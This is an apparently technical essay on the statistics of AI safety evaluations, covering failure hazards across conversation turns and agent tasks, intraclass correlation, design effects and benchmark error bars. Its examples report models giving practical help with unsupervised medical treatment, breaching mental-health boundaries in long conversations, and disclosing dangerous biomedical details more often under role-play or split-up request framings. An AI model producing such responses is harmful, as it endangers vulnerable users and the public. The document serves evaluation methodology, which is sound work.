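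An ordinary failure rate per token can be very different from a hazard. In the company's logs, the grader marked 0.04% of all tokens as offending text, and the average response had 300 tokens. Using 0.04% as the hazard would predict a failure in 11% of responses, but only 0.2% failed. The marked tokens came in groups, averaging 60 per failed response, and only the first in each response counts towards the hazard. There were 40 such first tokens among 6 million, which gives a failure rate of 0.2% for 300-token responses.

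If the hazard changes from step to step, the tester multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

P(no failure in t steps) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t).

This formula does not require independence, because each hazard already takes into account that all earlier steps passed.

A medical test shows how far a hazard can differ from the share of responses that fail. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) ran 500 scripted conversations with each of eight models. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks about medicine. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in different words. An automatic judge marked a response as unsafe if it gave practical help with the plan, such as by recommending a drug or a dose.

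The share of unsafe responses was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If the turns were independent, 87% of conversations would contain an unsafe response, but the actual share was 71.6%. The actual share was lower because, at the second and third turns, conversations with no earlier unsafe response were less likely than average to produce one. Jamil and Schmitt's counts imply that 54% of the conversations with a safe first response had an unsafe second one. Of the 1,350 conversations that were still safe after two turns, only 17% had an unsafe third response. Most of the unsafe third responses came from conversations that had already failed. With these hazards of 26%, 54% and 17%, multiplying the chances of getting through each turn safely gives the share of conversations with no unsafe response, and subtracting that from 100% gives almost exactly the observed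 71.6%.

By the third turn, most conversations with the weakest models had already failed, so the remaining ones came disproportionately from the stronger models. This change in the mix could lower the hazard at that turn even if no model became less likely to fail.

Some episodes end before any failure occurs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles these with the standard method for events that may never happen. The event it tracks is an agent's first "claim", which ends the run. Agents that reach the 20-step limit without a claim are treated as censored, which means they count in the denominator at every step up to the limit but provide no evidence about later steps.

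### The half-life argument

The simplest assumption about a long task is that the hazard stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this roughly describes how AI agents fail on software and research tasks. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which it succeeds half the time. In these data, a failure is any run that does not complete the task.

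Under a constant hazard, the 50% horizon T is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is T × ln(q)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

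Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. If each minute of human work carries the same independent risk of failure, the chance of success is the same whether we divide an hour's task into six pieces or sixty. The explanation would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed subtask would not fail the whole task.

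Early evidence fit the constant-hazard model reasonably well. Judging by eye, Ord found that the model's exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, matched METR's data about as well as METR's own log-logistic curve, which has two. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

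Other figures fit the half-life model less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes, they would be about three times shorter, so agents fail more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. He was persuaded by another researcher's analysis, which fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. Under this curve, the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard falls (κ < 1), stays constant (κ = 1) or rises (κ > 1). The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6.

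The next table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a one-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Length of task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The curves differ most at the high success rates that many users need. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

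The average hazard across tasks can fall even when the hazard within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 20% risk of failure at every step and the other half a 1% risk. The average hazard is 10.5% at the first step. After ten steps, few of the high-risk tasks are still in progress, and the average hazard has fallen to 3%. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

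*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided that tasks differ enough in difficulty. Tasks do seem to differ a lot. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on METR's tasks were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs had been independent.

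Repeated runs may help to separate the explanations. Under a constant hazard λ, two runs of a task of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task of length 2t with the same hazard, because e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt). The share of t-minute tasks on which two runs both succeed should therefore equal the share of 2t-minute tasks on which one run succeeds. The matching length will be less than 2t if the hazard rises during a task, because the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, and more than 2t if the hazard falls.

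Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. For the most capable models, the median matching length was about 1.3t in the older release and 1.4t in the newer, which suggests a rising hazard. No model in either release had a 95% interval entirely above 2t, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than those medians suggest. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models had intervals entirely below 2t in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR's data don't include the same task at different lengths, so nobody can use them to check the second assumption. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely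 to fail as they work through a task.

Some conversions don't require knowing the hazard within a task. For example, a manager who wants the success rate on four-hour tasks like METR's can use the observed rate at that length. The hazard does matter when deciding whether an agent that has worked for two hours without a failure should continue for another two.

### Extrapolating to longer conversations

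OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a reason to expect the hazard to rise in some conversations. It states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

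Suppose a tester runs conversations of 20 responses and finds a hazard of 0.1% per response. If the hazard stays constant, a conversation of 100 responses has a 9.5% chance of containing a failure. If it doubles after every 20 responses, the chance is 46%. The test would give the same result in both cases, because it ends before the hazard changes. Running more conversations of the same length would make the 0.1% estimate more precise, but it would not make the extrapolation to 100 responses more reliable.

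The limits p and kp do not solve this problem, because p must be the average rate over the whole conversation. Jamil and Schmitt's results show the effect of using the first-turn rate instead.

| Model | Unsafe at first turn | Predicted for three turns from the first-turn rate | Observed in three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 38% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 49% | 58.8% |
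| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 50% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 59% | 97.2% |

The prediction assumes independent turns with a constant failure rate. It is close for Grok 4.3 but much too low for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose observed rate is more than three times its first-turn rate (77%). Correlation between turns could not explain this, so the later responses must have had a higher failure rate. But Jamil and Schmitt changed the wording of the request at each turn, so the increase may be due more to the new wording than to the length of the conversation.

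Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested longer conversations about mental health. They used a language model to play 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with each of three chatbots. Each conversation ended at the first breach of a professional boundary, such as a promise that the patient would definitely be fine. When the simulated patient followed a fixed plan, the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average, so a five-turn test would probably have missed many breaches. When the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies, the average fell to turn 4.64. Both kinds of patient were designed to increase the pressure over time, so again length is not the only possible cause of the breaches.

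In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in long conversations that it had selected as likely to cause failures. It did not state the unit. If 95% of conversations were free of failures, 5% contained at least one. If 95% of responses were acceptable and failures were independent, about 92% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure.

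## How correlation reduces the effective sample size

The 10,000 responses in the opening case provide as much evidence about prompts in general as between 100 and 10,000 independent responses would. The number depends on how much the failure rate varies between prompts.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two observations from the same cluster. Here, a failed response counts as 1 and a passing response as 0. Suppose each prompt has its own failure rate, and responses to the same prompt are independent given that rate. Let p be the average of these rates over all prompts in the population, and V their variance.

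The chance that two responses to one prompt both fail is the square of that prompt's rate, and the average of these squares over all prompts is p² + V. For two responses to unrelated prompts, the chance is only p². The covariance of two outcomes from the same prompt is the difference, V. A single outcome has variance p(1 − p), so

ρ = V / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation between responses therefore also measures how much failure rates differ between prompts. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* derives the same ratio for outcomes of any kind. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) interprets ρ as the proportion of the total variance that lies between clusters.

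If the average failure rate is 10% and ρ is 0.2, then V is 0.018 and the prompts' failure rates have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. For example, 36% of prompts could have a failure rate of 28% while the other 64% never produce a failure. If one response fails, the chance that a second response to the same prompt fails is p + ρ(1 − p), or 28%. If the first response passes, the chance that the second fails is p(1 − ρ), or 8%.

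A tester can estimate ρ from the failure counts if there are at least two responses per prompt. For c prompts with m responses each, of which x fail on a given prompt, one estimator is

ρ̂ = 1 − [sum over prompts of x(m − x)/m] / [c(m − 1)p̂(1 − p̂)].

The sum in the numerator is large when individual prompts have mixed results. It is zero when every prompt either always fails or always passes, which makes ρ̂ equal to 1. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* uses a version of this estimator to measure how strongly certain genotypes cluster on farms.

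Suppose five prompts with ten responses each have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 failures. The overall failure rate is 10%, the sum is 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3, and the denominator is 5 × 9 × 0.09 = 4.05, so ρ̂ = 1 − 3.3/4.05 = 0.19. Five prompts are too few to estimate ρ reliably. Rutterford and colleagues write that the uncertainty about ρ is often large even in medical trials.

### The design effect

Now suppose a tester has c clusters with m responses each, where m is the cluster size and no longer the average number of failures per failed conversation. The number of failures in one cluster is the sum of m outcomes. Its variance contains m variances of p(1 − p) each, plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

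Var(failures in one cluster) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The clusters are independent, so the variance of the total number of failures is c times as large. To get the pooled failure rate, the tester divides the total by cm, which divides the variance by (cm)²:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/(cm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the ordinary binomial variance for cm independent trials. The bracket is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Dividing the nominal count by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

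n_eff = cm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles it.

If ρ is 0, all prompts have the same failure rate. The design effect is then 1, and the effective sample size is the total number of responses. If ρ is 1, all responses to a prompt have the same outcome. The design effect is then m, and the effective sample size is c, the number of prompts.

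In practice, ρ can be close to 1. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models 225 short scenarios with two defensible options each, and recorded which option each model chose. They repeated every scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely continuation. The median ρ was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones.

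A small ρ can also greatly reduce the effective sample size when m is large, because the design effect depends on ρ multiplied by m − 1. In an example from Kaur, a test set has 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

### The ceiling

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives

n_eff = c / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

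As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. With the number of prompts fixed at c, the effective sample size therefore cannot exceed c/ρ, however many responses the tester collects. For 50 prompts and a ρ of 0.2, the limit is 250.

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 1.8 | 139 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 208 |
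| 200 | 10,000 | 40.8 | 245 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 250 |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 20 to 200 adds 9,000 responses, but they are equivalent to only 37 more independent ones and reduce the standard error by 8%.

We can also solve the formula for the number of responses per prompt needed to reach a target effective size N:

m = N(1 − ρ) / (c − Nρ).

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the version of this formula for a single cluster. In the example with 50 prompts, reaching an effective sample size of 200 takes 16 responses per prompt, 240 takes 96, and 249 takes 996. A target of 250 makes the formula's denominator zero, so no number of responses is enough.

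With only one cluster, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports on language models rating the same item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the least correlated ratings, doubling the number of ratings to 20 would raise the effective sample size from 1.81 to 1.89, and the limit is 1.99.

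In the opening case, with 100 responses per prompt, a ρ of 0.2 gives a design effect of 20.8 and an effective sample size of 481. The effective sample size describes the variance of the estimated rate. Kaur warns that substituting it into a binomial formula gives only a rough approximation. The inaccuracy matters most when failures are rare.

### New prompts or more samples

For any fixed total number of responses and any ρ above 0, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt. This is the best design if new prompts take no effort to obtain. A developer with a large log of real requests is close to that position and can draw a new prompt for each trial.

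Usually a new prompt costs something, because someone has to write it, check it and perhaps prepare a scoring guide. Let a be the cost of a new prompt and b the cost of running and grading one response. A test of c prompts with m responses each costs c(a + bm), and its variance is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/c. When we multiply the two, c cancels:

cost × variance ∝ (a + bm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

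The best m is the one that makes this product smallest, whatever the budget. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

| Cost of a new prompt, in responses (a/b) | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 44 | 20 | 10 | 3 |

The same algebra answers the question for a tester who has already begun. With m responses to each prompt so far, a new prompt is worth more per unit of cost than further samples of the old ones as long as

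a/b < m²ρ/(1 − ρ).

Suppose a study has 50 prompts with 20 responses each, and the correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.2. The effective sample size is 208.3. Generating one more response to each prompt adds 50 responses and raises the effective sample size to 210.0, while adding one new prompt with 20 responses raises it to 212.5. Adding the new prompt is more efficient unless preparing it takes more resources than generating about 100 responses.

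Suppose a new prompt costs as much as 100 responses, ρ is 0.2 and the budget would cover 6,000 responses. The best choice is 50 prompts with 20 responses each, which gives an effective sample size of 208. One response per prompt would allow 59 prompts and an effective size of 59, while 200 per prompt would allow 20 prompts and an effective size of 98. But 10 or 40 responses per prompt would each give about 195, only 6% below the best choice, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning.

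The calculation assumes that each new prompt is drawn independently from the target population. A reworded copy of an old prompt is easier to write, but its outcomes will mostly match the original's. Even when new prompts are easy to obtain, a tester needs more than one response per prompt to estimate ρ, to see which prompts fail only occasionally, or to estimate how often an attacker succeeds within ten attempts.

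None of these reasons justifies 30 repeats at temperature 0. Didenko and colleagues kept the two options in the same order throughout their main run and plan another run with the order swapped. Two responses per scenario, one in each order, would have required a fifteenth as many responses as 30 repeats and would also have tested whether an option's position affects how often the models choose it.

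### Clusters of unequal size

Conversations, users and prompt templates rarely supply equal numbers of responses. If cluster i has m_i responses, the variance of its failure count is m_i × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m_i − 1)ρ]. Adding these up and dividing by the square of the total number of responses gives a design effect of

1 + (m′ − 1)ρ, where m′ = (sum of m_i²) / (sum of m_i).

The ordinary average cluster size gives each cluster the same weight. But how much information is lost depends on how many other responses share each response's cluster, and most responses come from the large clusters. The weighted average m′ is the cluster size averaged over responses.

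Suppose a log contains 100 conversations, 90 with 2 responses each and 10 with 82 each. There are 1,000 responses, so the ordinary average is 10 per conversation. But 82% of the responses come from the ten long conversations, and m′ is 67.6. If ρ is 0.1, the ordinary average gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of 526. Using m′ gives the correct figures, 7.66 and 131.

The average m′ equals the ordinary average cluster size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their ordinary average. In this log, CV is 2.4. The two averages are equal only if all clusters are the same size. Otherwise, using the ordinary average makes the sample look more informative than it is. Rutterford and colleagues give the same warning to designers of medical trials.

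The tester can recover some of the lost precision by changing the weights. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*, a review of the medical literature, describes a comparison of three weightings in which the one designed to minimise variance required the smallest sample. The three weightings give quite different results when applied to the log.

| Weighting | Effective sample size |
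|---|---|
| Every response equal (the pooled rate) | 131 |
| Every conversation equal | 198 |
| Minimum variance | 254 |

The minimum-variance weight of a conversation is m_i/[1 + (m_i − 1)ρ]. A long conversation then counts about five times as much as a short one, compared with 41 times in the pooled rate. Comparing these weightings is fair only if long and short conversations have the same failure rate. If they don't, each weighting estimates a different quantity, as with the agent episodes of 10 and 910 steps, and the tester should choose the quantity before considering variance.

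### Miller's error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought these methods to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. The score on a question is then the sum of an expected score, x, which depends on the question, and a random part, which differs each time the model answers. With n questions and m answers to each,

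Var(average score) = [Var(x) + (average within-question variance)/m] / n.

Var(x) is the variance between questions, and more answers to the same questions cannot reduce it. For pass-or-fail scores, Var(x) is ρp(1 − p) and the variance within questions is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), so this formula gives the same variance as the design effect.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, which corresponds to the ceiling of c/ρ effective observations, or three per question.

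If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the tester can record the probability it assigns to the correct token instead of sampling an answer. This removes the within-question variance completely, so the test reaches the ceiling without repeated sampling.

Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it. At temperature 0, a model always gives its more likely answer to a true-or-false question, so a 60% chance of being correct becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In the example, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4 and ρ rises to 1. The expected score can also change, rising from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

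Questions can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For this case Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of scores:

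SE = √[sum over clusters of (sum of (s − s̄) in the cluster)²] / n.

In the earlier example, five prompts had 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 failures in ten responses each, an average of one failure per prompt. The deviations from that average are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 12. The clustered standard error is therefore √12/50, or 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points from the binomial formula. The ratio is 1.63, and its square is the design effect, 2.7. This calculation requires no separate estimate of ρ and works for clusters of unequal size, but it is unreliable when there are few clusters.

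Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. For each benchmark, squaring the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error gives the design effect, and dividing Miller's question count by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

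| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third as many effective observations, partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has three or four. Cluster size alone cannot explain the gap, because even if answers within each passage were perfectly correlated, RACE-H would have an effective sample size of roughly 1,000, close to DROP's.

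On MGSM, where the clusters are equal in size, the design effect implies a ρ of 0.28. This is surprisingly low for translations of the same problem, and means a model that solves a problem in one language can easily fail it in another. The ten versions of a problem provide almost as much information as three independent problems.

Results on questions built from a common rule can be much more strongly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average ρ was 0.896 and the design effect about 40, which left an effective sample size of roughly 130. For a model scoring 75%, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

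Miller concludes that Meta's published confidence intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow, because Meta calculated them as if all questions were independent.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

Shared prompts reduce the precision of a single model's failure rate, but they can increase the precision of a comparison between models. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides an example of each effect. Żatuchin gave four models with web search 120 prompts asking for help in choosing an estate agent, a car salesperson or an insurance broker in several European cities. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 2,400 responses in total. The outcome was whether a response named an individual professional, which is not a failure but is also a yes-or-no result.

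With 20 responses per prompt, the intraclass correlation ρ was 0.258. The design effect was therefore 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, which reduces the 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. The models named someone in 25.8% of responses. Żatuchin's 95% interval for this rate, 24.1% to 27.6%, matches a calculation that treats all 2,400 responses as independent. With the effective sample size of 407, the same method gives about 21.8% to 30.3%.

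The correlation also differed by market. The design effect was 2.31 for Polish prompts and 8.86 for prompts about the Baltic cities. The 780 Baltic responses were thus equivalent to about 88 independent ones, while Ireland's 420 responses were equivalent to almost as many, 87. A value of ρ from one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to another.

Żatuchin did not apply the design effect when comparing the models. All four answered the same prompts, so a prompt that tends to elicit names raises every model's rate, and subtracting one model's rate from another's removes much of that effect. Statisticians call this blocking. Applying the design effect of 5.90 would have widened the margin of error when it should have narrowed.

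To see when this works, let r be the correlation between two models' rates across prompts. It is 1 if the models' rates rise and fall together by equal amounts, and 0 if they are unrelated. For two models with the same p and ρ, and m responses per model to each of the same c prompts,

Var(difference) = 2p(1 − p)/c × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m].

The table applies the formula to 120 prompts and five responses per model, with p at 25% and ρ at 0.258.

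| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 3.6 points |
| Same prompts, r = 0.5 | 2.9 points |
| Same prompts, r = 1 | 2.2 points |
| 600 independent responses per model | 2.5 points |

Using the same prompts is better than using different ones whenever r is above 0, but it is better than having fully independent responses only if r exceeds 1 − 1/m, which is 0.8 here. The same prompts are probably difficult for different models, but the tester has to check whether r is that high.

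Żatuchin tested the differences between models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produced gaps as large as the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol named someone in 21.8% of its responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. This gap is about 6.0 standard errors from zero in an ordinary test that ignores the prompts, and 6.85 in a test that compares the models within each prompt. Both within-prompt tests assume that the models behave identically on every prompt. Their results are strong evidence that the models differ on these 120 prompts, but they don't measure how much the gap would vary with a new set of prompts.

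Miller recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason, and calls the gain in precision "free". In one example, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5. Miller states that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. The paper's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a calculation that uses 1/9 and gives 969 questions. Using 1/12 gives 727.

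When each prompt belongs to only one side of a comparison, the design effect applies in full. Żatuchin also compared nine English prompts with their translations into local languages. The models named someone in 66 of 180 responses to the English prompts and 28 of 180 responses to the translations. If all 360 responses were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in a million. The design effect for this comparison was 6.49, which raises the probability to 7.4%. The gap may well be real, but nine pairs of prompts are too few to establish that.

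Results can still be clustered when models are compared question by question, because one model's advantage may be concentrated in certain topics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each, and calculated ρ for the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The median ρ was only 0.001, but with clusters of this size even that gives a design effect of nearly 2. For one pair, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, so the benchmark's roughly 12,000 questions provided about as much information as 380 independent ones. The estimates for individual pairs are uncertain because there are only 14 subjects.

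Whether to apply such a correction depends on the claim. Didenko and colleagues cite econometric work that bases the decision on how the researcher drew the sample, not on correlation alone. If the claim is that one model is better than another across academic subjects in general, the 14 subjects are a small sample of all possible subjects and the correction is necessary. If the claim covers only those 14 subjects, in their present proportions, the differences between them are not a source of sampling error.

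## Correlation from shared prompts, seeds, scaffolds and graders

Two responses in the same test can share a prompt, a scaffold, a grader and a training run. Each of these can make their outcomes more alike, but a design effect calculated from the prompts alone accounts only for the shared prompt.

### Nested and crossed factors

A factor is anything that can differ between responses, and its levels are the particular prompts, scaffolds or graders in the test. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Sampled responses are nested in prompts because each response answers only one prompt, and the seventh response to a question about locks doesn't correspond to any particular response to a question about poisons. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. For example, prompts and scaffolds are crossed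 if a tester runs every prompt in each of three scaffolds.

Many tests contain both arrangements. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tests whether language models give away dangerous biomedical details. It uses 24 scenarios, each describing a different misuse of research knowledge, with four in each of six risk domains. Every scenario is framed in four ways (as role-play, an academic document, a historical record or a series of smaller questions), and each framing has five variants. Scenarios are nested in domains and variants in framings, but every scenario occurs with every framing and variant, which makes 24 × 4 × 5 = 480 prompts.

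The number of responses a factor affects depends on how many share it. An unusually hard prompt affects only the responses to that prompt, while a lenient grader who scores the whole test shifts every result in the same direction.

### Variance components

For responses nested in prompts, the variance formula in the previous section has two parts, one for differences between prompts and one for differences between responses to the same prompt. Statisticians call these parts variance components. If a tester crosses n_P prompts with n_S scaffolds and samples m responses for each combination, there are four:

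Var(p̂) = σ²_P/n_P + σ²_S/n_S + σ²_PS/(n_P × n_S) + σ²_R/(n_P × n_S × m).

Here σ²_P is the variance between prompts, σ²_S the variance between scaffolds and σ²_R the variance between repeated responses. The interaction, σ²_PS, measures how much a scaffold's effect differs from prompt to prompt. The formula divides each component by the number of levels, or combinations of levels, that the tester sampled.

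If the tester uses only one scaffold, n_S is 1 and the whole of σ²_S remains, however many prompts and responses there are. Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and the variance components are 0.018 for prompts, 0.0009 for scaffolds, 0.0045 for the interaction and 0.0666 for responses. The scaffold component is the smallest of the four and corresponds to a standard deviation of three percentage points between scaffolds' failure rates. The next table shows the results of sampling ten responses per prompt in a single scaffold.

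| Prompts | Responses | Standard error calculated from the test | Actual standard error | 95% intervals that contain the average rate across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | 9% |

The calculated error shrinks because a test with one scaffold contains no information about differences between scaffolds. The interval therefore narrows around the rate for that scaffold, which may be several points from the average. Spreading the first 1,000 responses over five scaffolds, with two responses per combination, gives an actual standard error of 2.1 points, which is lower than that from 100,000 responses in one scaffold.

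Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) show the same pattern. Ordinary 95% intervals that ignored the choice of prompt wording and AI grader contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

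### Prompts written from the same scenario

The 480 prompts in BioDisclose come from only 24 scenarios, so Zhu and colleagues based their statistics on 24 scenario-level failure rates. They counted a response as a failure if it gave relevant technical details, such as materials, quantities or some of the steps. To get a 95% interval, they drew 24 scenarios at random with replacement, kept all 20 prompts for each one, recalculated the failure rate, and repeated this 10,000 times.

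Comparing each interval's width with that of an ordinary binomial interval gives an approximate design effect, which in turn gives an effective sample size and ρ.

| Model | Failure rate | 95% interval | Effective sample size | Approximate ρ within scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 3.1% to 16.7% | about 70 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 13.8% to 29.6% | about 100 | 0.19 |
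| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 24.8% to 49.0% | about 60 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 43.3% to 54.6% | about 300 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 54.6% to 73.1% | about 100 | 0.19 |

The same prompts provide about five times as much information about DeepSeek as about Gemini, probably because the two models react to different factors. Gemini's failure rate hardly changes with the framing (33% to 38%), so its failures depend mostly on the scenario. DeepSeek's rate ranges from 19% under role-play to 68% when the prompt breaks the request into parts. Every scenario has all four framings, so this variation averages out within each scenario and doesn't widen the interval. A design effect calculated for one model may therefore be badly wrong for another, even on identical prompts.

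The scenarios also matter when comparing models. Gemini and DeepSeek differ by 12.5 percentage points. If all 960 responses were independent, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 0.008%. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models scenario by scenario and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found a probability of 5.6%.

### Sampling seeds and temperature 0

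A new sampling seed changes only the random choices a model makes while writing. The prompt, the scaffold, the grader and the model's weights stay the same. Repeating a test with new seeds therefore reduces the response component, σ²_R, but not the other terms in the sum.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) may be the largest measurement of this component for agents so far. It covers every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, each run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. In each task, an agent tries to resolve a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the solution. The outcome is task success rather than unwanted behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same.

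Across the 12 combinations, the best and worst of the ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a published improvement of two or three points may be noise if it was measured with one pass.

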